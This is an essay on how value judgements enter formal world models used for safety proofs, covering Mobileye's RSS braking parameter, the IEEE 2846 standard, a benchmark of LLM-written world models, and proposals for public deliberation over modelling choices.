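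A defender of the value-free ideal can reply that these judgements come before the modelling. The client says how many false alarms are tolerable, and the engineer finds the threshold that meets that limit. Sterrett (2013), in *The Morals of Model-Making*, asks whether values enter engineering models only when people specify and use them, and gives examples to show how much else an engineer has to consider while making the model. The reply works well for the fall alarm, since a client can easily have a view on false alarms, but it works for the terrain map only if somebody thinks of wetlands before the software removes them.

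### A rule for keeping a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a formal model of safe driving from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and driverless systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted a proof because testing would take too long. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and assume that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. To support that figure by driving, a company would need about a billion hours on the road, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and would need to start again whenever it changed the planning software. Simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because a new version might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and a simulator that was accurate for the old version may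 not include their reaction.

They also rule out proving that a car will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, can't stop one of them from hitting it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying parked. RSS is therefore designed to prove that the car will never *cause* an accident. It gives a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that what counts as careful depends on social norms, which change over time and which courts gradually clarify.

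The simplest rule concerns two cars in one lane. Let *v* be the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes a time *t* to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. It assumes that the car ahead will never brake harder than *B*. The minimum safe distance follows from the worst case that these assumptions allow:

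1. The car ahead suddenly brakes at *B*. A car that slows steadily from speed *s* at rate *r* takes *s*/*r* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *s*/2, so it covers *s*²/2*r*. The car ahead therefore stops after *u*²/2*B*.
2. The car behind has not responded yet and is still accelerating. In the time *t* it covers *vt* + ½*at*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*.
3. The car behind then brakes at *b* and covers another (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* before it stops.

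The distance between them has to make up the difference:

***d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B***

If this is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough as long as *B* is larger than *b*, because once the car ahead is slower, it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The car behind responds in 1 second, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 21 metres before it brakes, reaches 22 metres per second, and needs another 60.5 metres to stop, for a total of 81.5 metres. The required gap is that total minus the front car's braking distance, which depends on *B*.

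| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Car ahead stops in | Minimum distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 48.2 m | 1,350 |
| 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 10 m/s² | 20.0 m | 61.5 m | 1,080 |
| No limit | 0 m | 81.5 m | 830 |

The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance. Raising the assumed limit from 6 to 10 reduces the number of cars a lane can carry by a fifth.

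To complete the proof, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the distance falls below the minimum. A car in a dangerous situation must start braking at *b* or harder within the time *t*, and continue until the danger has passed or it has stopped. Each dangerous period then ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one, however long the journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of the proof that researchers checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

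Whether *B* is 6, 8 or 10, the proof shows that the car won't hit the one ahead as long as the one ahead brakes no harder than *B*, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these numbers. But the choice affects safety on the road. If a car keeps a gap of 48.2 metres because *B* is set at 6 m/s², and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind could hit it at about 29 kilometres an hour without having broken the rule.

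Many cars can brake harder than 6 m/s² on a dry road, so a model with that limit leaves out something real cars can do and is not a sound overapproximation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. A high limit makes the assumption fail less often but makes the car drive very defensively. With no limit, a car would have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still, which they say would make normal traffic impossible.

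*B* describes how other drivers behave, so it belongs to the world model rather than the safety specification. But choosing it means weighing rare crashes against slower, more crowded roads. Values seem to matter here in all three of the ways that are easily confused in climate models. They influenced the choice, since the model was designed to capture what society regards as reasonable care. They are needed to justify it, because no fact about brakes determines how much congestion is worth accepting to prevent a crash. And the choice changes the result by more than 13 metres.

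Intel and Mobileye have described RSS in both ways. Intel (2019), which owned Mobileye, presented it as a digital version of the social contract that makes people drive cautiously. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates parts of RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, calls its line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*", because it depends on what a particular society accepts. But a co-author of RSS, writing on Mobileye's website, answers critics under the heading "Math Not Morals" and denies that the model exists to protect manufacturers from liability. That heading fits the derivation, which anyone can check, but not the choice of *B*.

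### Who sets the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set parameters like *B*, because these determine what one driver may assume about another. They allow different values for rain, snow and ice, and for robots that respond faster than people.

In 2022, IEEE, an international engineering association, published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, which applies to any safety model for driverless cars, not only RSS. An overview from that year defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022). Whether a car can brake at 9 m/s² is a question of fact. But the definition doesn't say how often something has to happen before its rate is credible, so somebody still has to make the decision Rudner described and choose which rare events to ignore.

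The definition leaves room for very different assumptions about pedestrians. IEEE's review of the research found average walking speeds of about 1.5 metres per second, joggers at up to 4, and a maximum of 12.4 for someone running across a junction, which is as fast as an Olympic sprinter. A person standing 2 metres from a car's path needs about 1.3 seconds to walk into it and half a second to jog. A car designed to allow for any pedestrian suddenly running into the road has to drive very slowly along every street with a pavement, but one designed on the assumption that they will all walk could hit a child chasing a ball.

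The standard lists the quantities that a safety model has to limit in each situation, but it represents each limit by a symbol and so doesn't specify which of these speeds to use. For a car following another, the only required limit is on how hard the car in front will brake. The overview identified only two regulations that contained such numbers. A German rule lets a driverless car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations regulation classes braking above 5 m/s² by an automated lane-keeping system as an emergency manoeuvre. The overview also promotes the standard as a "framework for acceptable risk", and says its assumptions should help cars drive safely without restricting them unnecessarily. The engineers behind the standard evidently regard these assumptions as more than a description of traffic.

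IEEE's later *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes ways to find values for the symbols. According to the working group's web page (IEEE, *WG*), developers do this with particular performance targets in mind. A developer who aims for fewer crashes may therefore assume a larger *B* than one who aims for smoother traffic, and both can follow the standard. According to the same page, the standard doesn't cover errors of perception or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

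The standard also doesn't guarantee that two cars that comply with it are safe together. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points this out, and adds that the standard contains no procedure for assessing whether a car conforms and doesn't specify how the car should behave. Two compliant cars could be unsafe together if, for example, one company assumes that cars ahead brake at no more than 6 m/s², while another builds cars that brake at 9 m/s² in an emergency. Each company can defend its choice, but the first company's car may follow the second's too closely to avoid hitting it in an emergency stop.

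IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment to the standard that covers more situations and kinds of road user. It lists eight voting members, all of them companies, including Waymo, Nvidia, Uber and Zoox but not Mobileye. It also says that regulators such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attend as observers.

Mobileye still uses RSS, which it describes as the basis of how its driverless cars make decisions, using "reasonable worst-case assumptions". Mobileye's web page *Autonomous Driving* still listed RSS among the company's technologies in June 2026, when Mobileye announced its own robotaxi business. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports plans for about 100 vehicles in an American city in 2027 and roughly 17,000 within five years. If those plans succeed, the worst-case assumptions Mobileye considers reasonable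 will affect many people who have never heard of them.

### Could someone just measure them?

A defender of neutral world models can say that how hard people brake is an empirical question, so engineers should measure it. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, measured several quantities in the IEEE standard. They used almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, which recorded 1,124 vehicles and more than 7,000 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. They searched the footage with a computer program for four of the situations that the standard describes, and took the most extreme value in each as the limit. In 328 cases of one car following another, the hardest braking by the car ahead was 2.01 m/s².

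The figure of 2.01 m/s² is a fifth of the German one. At 20 metres per second, a car that assumed nobody would brake harder than 2.01 m/s² could follow at about 6 metres, compared with 62 under the German rule. (The formula for *d* requires the car ahead to brake harder than the one behind, so the 6 metres come instead from tracking the gap until both cars are going at the same speed.) Following that closely on a motorway would be unsafe, and Certad and colleagues don't suggest it. They were demonstrating a method, and the footage probably contained no emergency stops.

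The low figure comes from a small sample rather than from anyone's values. If 328 cases contain no braking above some level, the true rate of such braking could still be almost one case in a hundred, at 95 percent confidence. More footage would help, but it can only raise the maximum. Eventually the cameras will record a lorry hitting a bridge and stopping almost instantly, and engineers will have to decide whether to include it. They could use the 99.9th percentile instead of the maximum, but choosing that percentile means deciding how many violations of the assumption to accept.

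Measurement is still very useful. A regulator can use it to learn how many extra cases per million would be covered by raising the limit from 8 to 10, and that the change would require an extra 5 metres per car. Jeffrey and Betz recommend this kind of report.

The defender can then leave the decision to the regulator. If German law sets the number at 10 m/s², an engineer who uses it is following the law and makes no value judgement. The specification can also include the number as a condition, so that the car must avoid hitting the car ahead whenever that car brakes at 10 m/s² or less. This approach follows the separation view and works well for *B*, which is as visible and easy to change as a discount rate.

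Other parts of RSS are harder to hand over. If two cars are driving towards each other in the same lane, the model requires the one on the wrong side to brake harder than the one on the right side. Drone footage could show how hard drivers brake, but not how they *ought* to share the effort, so the model of the world contains a judgement about fault. A regulator could approve that judgement, but would first have to notice that it isn't a prediction.

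Some choices also came from the needs of the proof. An RSS car works out separately how each nearby car restricts its acceleration, then obeys the strictest limit. This takes little computation, but it works only if the rules never require a car to speed up and slow down at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider also requiring a car to accelerate a little when someone approaches fast from behind. That could conflict with the duty to brake for a car in front. Resolving the conflict would require analysing all the cars together, which would take much more computing and a different kind of proof. So RSS doesn't include the requirement to accelerate, although a separate rule requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

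That decision need not rest on a moral view, and the result agrees with the common-sense rule that drivers shouldn't hit the car in front. But the decision still affects who has to act and who is responsible when nobody does. The motive is also hard to classify, because a simple proof both helps people know that a car is safe and saves the manufacturer money. *Epistemic and Non-epistemic Values in Earthquake Engineering* suggests that some values have both epistemic and non-epistemic facets, and ease of proof seems to be one of them.

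### World models written by AI

Mobileye's engineers could spend years on one model because driving is the same task every day. A household robot or an office assistant constantly meets new situations, and nobody can write a formal model by hand for each one. Djaffal and colleagues therefore tested whether large language models could write these formal models. They wanted to know whether a formal model that runs correctly also represents the situation correctly.

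They asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn written descriptions into formal games. Each game had to list the players, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probability of moving from one state to another, and what each player can observe. The benchmark has 44 scenarios:

- 10 toy environments, for which the researchers wrote the models themselves to test their scoring method
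- 9 simple games with known rules
- 11 open-ended situations, for example involving scarce resources or unclear authority
- 14 situations in which local customs might matter

The language models produced 410 world models for the last three groups. Djaffal and colleagues first checked each one mechanically, for example by confirming that it ran and that its probabilities added up to 1. They then compared its structure with a reference, and finally used a checklist to look for anything missing or anything that didn't belong.

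The structural score, F1, combines coverage (the share of the reference that the generated model reproduces) and precision (the share of the generated model that matches the reference).

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

If a generated model contains all ten transitions in the reference and 30 others, its coverage is 1, its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4.

In the nine games, 134 of 135 generated models passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the average F1 was 0.366. Claude Opus 5 passed every mechanical check but had the lowest average F1, 0.171, because it added so much. In one game it added bids that the description explicitly ruled out, and its generated model grew to 101 states. The results were also unstable. Djaffal and colleagues gave each language model the same prompt three times per game, and only 4 of the 45 combinations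 of language model and game matched the reference all three times.

The invented bids are a plain error, and nothing suggests that a value judgement lay behind them, but other mismatches may not be errors. The researchers wrote the references, and an equally good model loses points for being more detailed. When they tested their scoring method, one of their own hand-written models scored only 0.68, which they attribute to its finer branching. Scores also varied more between games than between language models, which they take as a sign that some games allow several reasonable models. An F1 of 0.366 therefore doesn't mean that the language models got almost two-thirds of the world wrong, but someone given a model that passes the mechanical checks still knows little about which of several possible models it is.

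In the open-ended situations, most of the language models left things out instead of adding them. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 27 mechanical checks in the main comparison but reproduced only about 21 percent of the expected structure. The generated models also had too few players, on average between 30 and 77 percent of the number in the reference, depending on the situation. Suppose a specification requires that no player be worse off, and the model of a hospital includes the doctor and the patient at the front of the queue but not the patients behind them. A plan could then make those other patients wait longer and still pass verification.

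The language models also differed in whether their world models included chance. Of the valid world models compared, 10 of 11 from Claude Opus 5 contained uncertain outcomes, against 1 of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If a world model leaves out chance, a verifier may prove that a plan *will* work when another model of the same situation would show only that it probably will. The people relying on the proof might never learn that leaving out chance was a choice.

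These omissions are errors if the description clearly mentions the missing people or risks. Otherwise, somebody has to decide who is affected enough to include, and that decision needs an ethical reason even if a language model made it without having one. The results support the claim that values are needed to justify such choices, but give no evidence about what caused them.

### A dinner in Riyadh

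In one scenario, a robot at a private venue in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, is arranging the seating for a company dinner. The company has asked for men and women to sit together. A staff member privately tells the robot that the venue prefers them to sit apart. Djaffal and colleagues think that a faithful world model should leave this conflict open and not use the country's name to settle it.

From the same description, Qwen 3.8 produced a model with five possible endings and GPT-5.6 Sol one with two. Qwen's model included endings in which the company and the venue still disagreed, with separate endings for whether they had said so.

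The number of endings in a model limits which requirements a safety specification can include. If a model of the dinner could end only with mixed or separate tables, nobody could use it to write the requirement "the robot leaves the decision to the company and the venue", because no state in the model would correspond to that. The people writing the specification would be choosing between two seating plans, and might not realize that a third option was missing.

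Djaffal and colleagues ran each of the 14 cultural scenarios with and without the country's name. Naming the country changed the checklist scores by only 0.019 at most. They report that it lowered structural agreement for four of the five language models, by as much as 0.144 for Qwen.

This finding is weaker than it looks. According to a note in the paper, DeepSeek, one of the four, ran only with the country named, and the researchers inferred its other scores from the remaining models. That leaves three measured falls, of about 0.02, 0.06 and 0.14. Llama's score rose slightly, but a different provider hosted it in each condition. Each model was also sampled only once per scenario and condition. In the games, Qwen's scores for identical prompts had a standard deviation of 0.36. If its scores for the cultural scenarios are as noisy, the difference between two averages over 14 scenarios has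 a standard error of 0.36 × √(2/14), or about 0.14, which is as large as the largest of the three falls.

The individual cases have problems too. According to the paper's appendix, when the researchers removed the location from the dinner scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol's model could end with a "human HR review" and Llama's with a dismissed complaint. These outcomes make little sense for a dinner but fit another of the benchmark's scenarios, in which a robot handles an anonymous complaint about a manager. Somebody probably mixed up the two scenarios, so this part of the comparison can't be used as evidence.

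When the researchers set the complaint scenario in India, Llama wrote a model with 8 states in which the robot could go from analysing the evidence to acting on it in two steps. When they set it in the United States and mentioned Native Americans, Llama wrote a chain of 16 states. The complaint was equally unproven in both. This compares only one sample from each setting, but if the difference is real, the setting changed how much process came between an accusation and its consequences, and any proof about the robot would have depended on that.

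It is also unclear whether a country's name should make a difference. Employment law and customs differ between places, so a model that ignored the location could leave out a relevant fact. Djaffal and colleagues don't yet call the differences bias. They plan to show pairs of models, with the locations hidden, to at least two people who will judge whether the scenario justifies each difference. Nobody has done this yet, and only one of the researchers rated how serious the differences were. More samples could show whether the country has an effect, but the judges will still need a view on when a robot may rely on local custom against the wishes of the people it serves.

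### Reading a model and knowing why it is like that

In other work from 2026, Ciliberto and colleagues describe a system that requires a proof before each action. The parties to a contract agree in advance on the model that the proofs refer to. For terms that call for judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family, they choose an AI model and a prompt when they sign, and treat the model's answer as the truth. In one example, the contract requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the system refuses to book the agent's preferred hotel because the chosen model rates it 5. The rating is still a value judgement inside the formal description of the world, but both sides know where it is and agreed to it beforehand.

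When nobody has made such an agreement, people can review a generated world model only after it exists. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) sets two conditions for human control over machine learning in science. Scientists must be able to establish that a method meets the standards of their field (tracking) and to explain how it arrived at its result (tracing). A formal world model does well on tracking if the field has clear standards, since an expert can read every state and transition, but tracing is harder when a language model wrote the world model.

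The reasons for the choices in RSS are much easier to trace than those in the AI-written models. Readers can find out in the 2017 paper why an RSS car has no duty to speed up for a driver behind it, and can dispute the reason. A reviewer who compares the two models of the Riyadh dinner can read both in full and still not know whether GPT-5.6 Sol left out the other endings by mistake, out of a habit from training, or because two endings were enough for the task.

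## Who should make the value judgements in a model, and how

If modellers can't remove every value judgement from a model, somebody has to make the ones that remain. By default the modellers do, because they are building it. Harvard and Winsberg (2024), in *‘Managing values’ in health economics modelling*, compare the alternatives using LEAP, a Canadian model of asthma. Modellers use LEAP to estimate, among other things, whether air filters are a good use of health money. That depends partly on how much wildfire smoke Canadians will breathe over the next 16 years, which current climate models can't predict well.

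If the modellers assume too much smoke, the health system may waste money on filters. If they assume too little, people may have asthma attacks that filters would have prevented. Some people also worry that a forecast of worsening fires would lead officials to think they can't control fires, when land management makes a real difference.

### Telling people what the modellers chose

Under the least disruptive proposal, modellers still make the value judgements but disclose them. Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan argue that readers could then "backtrack" to the point where they disagree and work out what they would have concluded instead.

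This works well when only a few choices matter. Suppose a filter costs $100 a year and prevents asthma attacks worth $60 in a mild year and $180 in a smoky one. If a fraction *s* of years are smoky, the average benefit is 60 + 120*s*, which exceeds $100 when *s* is above one third. Modellers who publish that threshold don't have to decide how smoky the future will be. Officials can compare it with their own forecast and buy the filters if, for example, they expect smoke every other year. The modellers have still put a price on an asthma attack, but anyone who objects to that price can change it.

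The philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder doubts that many people have the time or skill to backtrack through complicated science. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, objects that scientists tend to disclose which dataset they used, when readers need to know how much worse the scientists considered one error than another.

In Winsberg's example, you ask an expert whether you can cross the road before a truck arrives. If the expert thinks being hit is 1,234 times as bad as having to wait, then by the threshold formula they should answer yes only if the chance of crossing safely is above 0.99919. If you think it is 1,269 times as bad, your threshold is 0.99921. You can take the advice, because you would disagree only if the chance fell between these thresholds. If the expert's figure were 50, the threshold would be about 0.98, and you would know to distrust a yes. But suppose the expert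 tells you only that they used an Acme speed detector, and that a Vandelay detector would have led to the opposite answer. Winsberg thinks this is nearly useless to you, since neither detector may be cautious enough for you.

He seems too pessimistic about the detectors. Someone who learns that a different instrument would reverse the advice knows that the advice is fragile, and can wait for the truck to pass. But he is right that scientists can't always tell whether their values or the evidence drove a choice, so they can't simply write their values down and hand them to someone else.

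Intemann (2024), in *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication*, accepts that openness about values is not enough to earn people's trust. She still defends a qualified form of openness, because its critics haven't shown that abandoning it would work better.

### Settling the choices in advance

The philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists should apply fixed, high standards of evidence whenever they address the public, and that institutions should set and enforce those standards. Readers wouldn't need to know each scientist's values, because every public claim would have met the same standards.

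Published guidelines already settle some modelling choices, such as the discount rate in health economics. But Harvard and Winsberg doubt that anyone could write guidelines detailed enough to cover every choice in a large model, and existing guidelines don't settle all the choices in LEAP. The IEEE driving standard has a similar gap, since it identifies which quantities developers should limit but doesn't set the limits.

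Winsberg adds that following a convention is itself a decision, because a scientist can always break the convention if enough is at stake. That is true, but conventions still have an advantage. When an institution adopts one publicly, people can find it and campaign to change it, which they can't do with a choice that one modeller made alone.

Another approach is to ask the public. Intemann argued in 2015 that social values may legitimately influence a climate model when they promote democratically endorsed aims. Jebeile and Crucifix find this view persuasive in *Value management and model pluralism in climate science* (2021). Schroeder proposes using the public's values for a study's headline result. LEAP's modellers could survey Canadians on how to represent future wildfires, use the majority's answer in the main analysis, and report the other answers alongside it. Rival research teams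 would then start from the same main assumptions, which would make it harder for political camps to cite only the studies that suit them.

The philosopher Soazig Le Bihan points out that a divided public has no single set of values to use. If 55 percent of people want the model to assume severe fires and 45 percent don't, the headline result reflects only one side's values. A majority may also be prejudiced. Schroeder would filter out racist and sexist values, along with those that rest on false beliefs, and give extra weight to groups that suffer discrimination. Le Bihan replies that deciding what to filter is a moral judgement too. Surveys are also imprecise. People can easily say they care about the environment, but modellers need to know how much they would give up for it.

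Wendy Parker and Greg Lusk suggested in 2019 that climate scientists who provide a service should instead consider which errors its users most want to avoid. Parker has since proposed that, before the work starts, users give scientists a written brief stating what they want to know, which mistakes would hurt them most, and what form the answer should take.

This suits private commissions, but the users are hard to identify in public ones. Anyone might develop asthma, and every taxpayer helps to pay for the filters. The buyer is the obvious user of a driverless car, but pedestrians bear much of the risk. The brief also has to state *how much* worse one mistake is than another. If users tell modellers only that they must never exaggerate the benefit of filters, the modellers can comply by assuming that filters have no benefit.

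### More models and more people

Parker and Winsberg worry that a climate model may inform some people better than others about their own future. Jebeile and Crucifix call this problem "epistemic inequality". Of 23 selected models in the fifth phase of CMIP, seven came from the United States and three from Japan, but none came from Africa or South America. The sixth phase added groups from Brazil, South Africa, India and elsewhere, though large regions still have few models.

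One proposal is to treat a collection of models as a collection of expert judgements, and to choose its members to cover a wide range of priorities instead of accepting whichever models exist. Some rich countries can already be selective. Scientists preparing Switzerland's national climate scenarios, for example, discarded regional models that simulated unrealistic amounts of snow on the Alps. A poorer country may have fewer models to choose from and shorter weather records to test them against. Regional modelling programmes now cover 14 parts of the world, but a regional model takes its starting conditions from a global one and can inherit its errors.

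Someone also has to decide what to do when the models disagree. *On Elephants and Octopuses* discusses John's proposal that scientists offer several perspectives and policymakers choose which should count most. Winsberg doubts that outsiders could tell which values a research group's work reflects.

Formal models could avoid that difficulty, because a verifier can check the same plan against several models and report which ones it fails in. Nobody would need to know what each group valued. But if regulators insisted that a plan be safe in every model, adding models, like widening a bound, would make the verifier reject more plans that are safe in reality.

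The public could also help to build the model. Harvard, Winsberg and colleagues (2021) argue for this in *Value judgments in a COVID-19 vaccination model*, using a model from British Columbia. In April 2021 the province had to decide whether to give front-line workers the AstraZeneca vaccine immediately or make them wait for a different one. The AstraZeneca vaccine protected people from COVID-19 but could cause a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder.

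The model's builders did not formally collaborate with the public, so the case can't show what public participation would change. Harvard and colleagues, who include one of the builders, go through the finished model and point out where other people might have chosen differently. The builders used two official estimates of the clotting risk.

| Estimate | Chance of the disorder | Share of cases that are fatal | Deaths per million vaccinated |
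|---|---|---|---|
| European regulator | 1 in 153,000 | 21% | 1.4 |
| Canadian advisory committee | 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 4.0 |

A reader might have feared that the disorder affected 1 in 50,000 people, which would mean 8 deaths per million at the Canadian fatality rate, but the results didn't cover that case. The builders also assumed that each infected person would infect at least 1.15 others on average, although the estimate for the north of the province was between 0.93 and 1.02. Someone who worked from home there had good reason to consider waiting, but couldn't use the model to check whether waiting was safer. The model included age, sex and front-line work, but left out race, income and household size. A few people from the north, or from crowded households, might have noticed these gaps. They could also have asked for the level of clotting risk at which waiting becomes safer, a threshold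 like the one-in-three figure for air filters.

Some modellers have worked with outsiders from the start. *Participatory Mathematical Modeling Approach for Policymaking* describes a COVID-19 model for Jordan and names the health minister, a senior ministry official, researchers from Oxford and World Health Organization staff as participants. Taking part probably helped the officials understand the results they were going to use, but it isn't the public involvement that Harvard and colleagues have in mind. Early public participants in health modelling projects described the experience as "working in the dark".

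Winsberg thinks collaboration is the best prospect, because people who make a choice together don't have to translate their values into instructions first. But he isn't very hopeful about it. Only the modellers can explain the options to a panel of citizens, and they may steer the panel without meaning to. It is also unclear whose view should prevail if the panel and the modellers still disagree.

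Most of these writers now favour some mixture. Harvard and Winsberg would involve the whole team, including patients and members of the public, in choices that could change the result, such as the severity of wildfires. The team would follow guidelines where they exist and let modellers make the remaining choices openly. Roussos (2024), in *Managing values in climate science*, also wants scientists to be transparent about values and to study their influence, and adds that philosophers can't determine the right values without climate scientists. AI researchers face a similar problem when they train one system to serve people who disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats weighting groups by their share of the population, seeking consensus and protecting the worst-off as expressions of different moral priorities, so there is no neutral way to combine preferences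 there either. There is little evidence about which mixture works, and Harvard and Winsberg call for studies of the effects.

### Choices that nobody can list

Most of these proposals require somebody to know which choices a model contains. Winsberg has long argued that nobody knows this for climate models, and he thinks smaller models have the same problem. His example is a model of the effects of a minimum alcohol price in South Africa. Its builders made a great many choices, one of which was to divide drinkers into five wealth groups. With ten groups, they could have seen whether the policy shifted wealth between the poorest tenth of the population and the next tenth. Someone who cares most about the very poor would want ten groups, while someone who cares most about the lives saved might prefer five, so that the redistribution doesn't distract from them.

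The choice of five groups is easier to find in a formal model, because the number has to appear there somewhere. But an auditor could find it without realising that there could have been ten groups, or knowing what ten would have revealed.

Suppose a safety specification requires that no wealth group becomes poorer on average. A policy costs each person in the poorest tenth 60 rand a month and leaves each person in the next tenth 60 rand better off. If the model divides people into five equal groups, those two tenths form a single group whose average doesn't change, so the proof succeeds. If it uses ten groups, the proof fails because the poorest group becomes poorer. The five-group model contains no false statement, but an auditor could read all of it without learning that the poorest people lose money.

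Omissions are even harder to interpret. Harvard and colleagues cite interviews in which health economists said they had left age and sex out of some models to avoid discrimination. This is unusually direct evidence of values causing a modelling choice. A reader of those models couldn't tell whether age and sex were left out on principle or for lack of data.

Formality helps more once somebody has suggested an alternative. A reviewer who wonders about using ten wealth groups can rerun the proof with ten and see how the choice affects the result, without finding out why anyone made it. This avoids much of the difficulty about unstated values. But twenty choices with two options each give 1,048,576 versions of a model. Changing one choice at a time takes only 20 extra proofs, though it misses cases where two changes matter only in combination. Rerunning proofs also can't test an option that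 nobody has thought of.

### The British call for public deliberation

In October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4 million for research on how society should govern the systems ARIA hoped to build through its Safeguarded AI programme. It wanted two to six teams from law, economics and the social and political sciences to work for up to 18 months. Their tasks included finding ways for representative groups to deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable levels of risk, and ways to bargain when people's goals could not be reconciled.

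ARIA's plan assigned the world models to experts in each field and left specifications and risk thresholds to public deliberation. This division of labour is close to the separation view. It was not strict, because ARIA also invited the deliberation teams to work with the developers of its modelling tools and said it would welcome algorithms for use in world models.

One tool in the call is the societal risk curve, which engineers use in nuclear energy and aviation. It plots how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. The public, or a regulator on its behalf, can draw a second curve for the highest frequency the public will accept. For an AI system running a regional power grid, for example, people might accept one accident in 10 years that kills anyone, one in 100 years that kills 10 or more, and one in 1,000 years that kills 100 or more.

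Suppose accidents killing 1 to 9 people happen 0.05 times a year and accidents killing 10 to 99 happen 0.004 times a year. At least 100 people die only if both of the region's main power stations fail on the same winter day, and each station fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in a million, or 0.00009 times in a 90-day winter. But if one failure in ten comes from extreme cold that stops both stations, they fail together on about one day in 10,000, or 0.009 times a winter. Adding up the frequencies from the bottom row upwards gives the two curves.

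| People killed | Highest acceptable frequency per year | If stations fail independently | If cold can stop both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.063 |
| 10 or more | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| 100 or more | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 0.009 |

The system meets all three limits in the first model but breaks two of them in the second. An assumption in the world model therefore determined the verdict, even though the public chose the limits.

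Setting the limits is clearly a value judgement. In the table, the acceptable frequency falls tenfold each time the death toll rises tenfold. People who especially dread large disasters might want it to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001 and then 0.00001, and the system would then fail in both models. Whether cold can stop both stations is a question of fact, but if a region has few extreme winters on record, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule that out. A panel that deliberated only about the limits would not learn of that decision.

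ARIA funded six teams. The Institute for Law & AI is working on AI systems that follow the law, and the Centre for Future Generations is studying the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI. The AI & Democracy Foundation works on public deliberation about specifications, and a team at the University of Warwick is studying how to combine people's safety preferences. The University of Birmingham and CISPA, a German security research centre, are looking for ways to verify an AI system's safety while preserving privacy. The Meaning Alignment Institute's project, on "better formal models of society", sounds the closest to world models.

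The projects were due to start in March 2025, and results have begun to appear. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), from the Warwick project, applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, to collective consent. This mainly concerns what people will accept, and therefore the specification. ARIA's list of the teams describes their aims, not their findings, and mentions specifications and verification as the things to align with society's values. It doesn't indicate whether any team has changed an assumption in a world model.

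Work on privacy could even make such assumptions harder to see. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) presents a method for proving that a secret system meets a public specification without disclosing anything else about the system, so a company could satisfy a regulator without revealing its designs. But if the secret part also described the system's surroundings, outsiders could confirm that the proof was valid without learning, for instance, that this description treated the two power stations as independent.

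### What a reviewer could ask for

A reviewer can reasonably ask a model's builders which alternatives they considered, whether any of them would change the verdict, and who is responsible for each choice, but can't expect a complete list of the values behind the model. For the power grid, part of the builders' reply might look like this.

| Choice in the model | Alternative | Does the verdict change? | Who answers for it |
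|---|---|---|---|
| The stations fail independently | One failure in ten stops both | Yes, it breaks the limits for 10 and 100 deaths | Grid operator |
| Winter lasts 90 days | 120 days | No | Grid operator |
| Smaller accidents stay as common as now | Twice as common | Yes, it narrowly breaks the limit for one death | Energy regulator |

The length of winter needs no further debate, at least on its own, but the other two choices do. A panel of citizens could discuss both without reading the model, which would be much easier than reviewing every assumption.

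Builders should explain important omissions too. *Scientific Models and Decision Making* points out that leaving something out can mean that the builders thought it didn't matter, or that they thought it was another model's job. Ordinary climate models omit the cost of cutting emissions, for example, because their builders expect officials to learn about it elsewhere. If builders say that another model covers an omission, a reviewer should check that the other model exists. A lack of good data doesn't fully explain an omission, because the builders could have used poor data with a warning, or not built the model.

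Researchers already test whether a model's verdict changes when the values used to judge its outcomes change. *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling* uses a simple vaccination model and varies the priority given to reducing total illness, sharing illness fairly and sharing the vaccine's side effects fairly. The best vaccination strategy depends on these priorities. In a safety proof, the criteria for judging outcomes would be part of the specification. A reviewer of a world model needs the same test for the assumptions that produce the outcomes.

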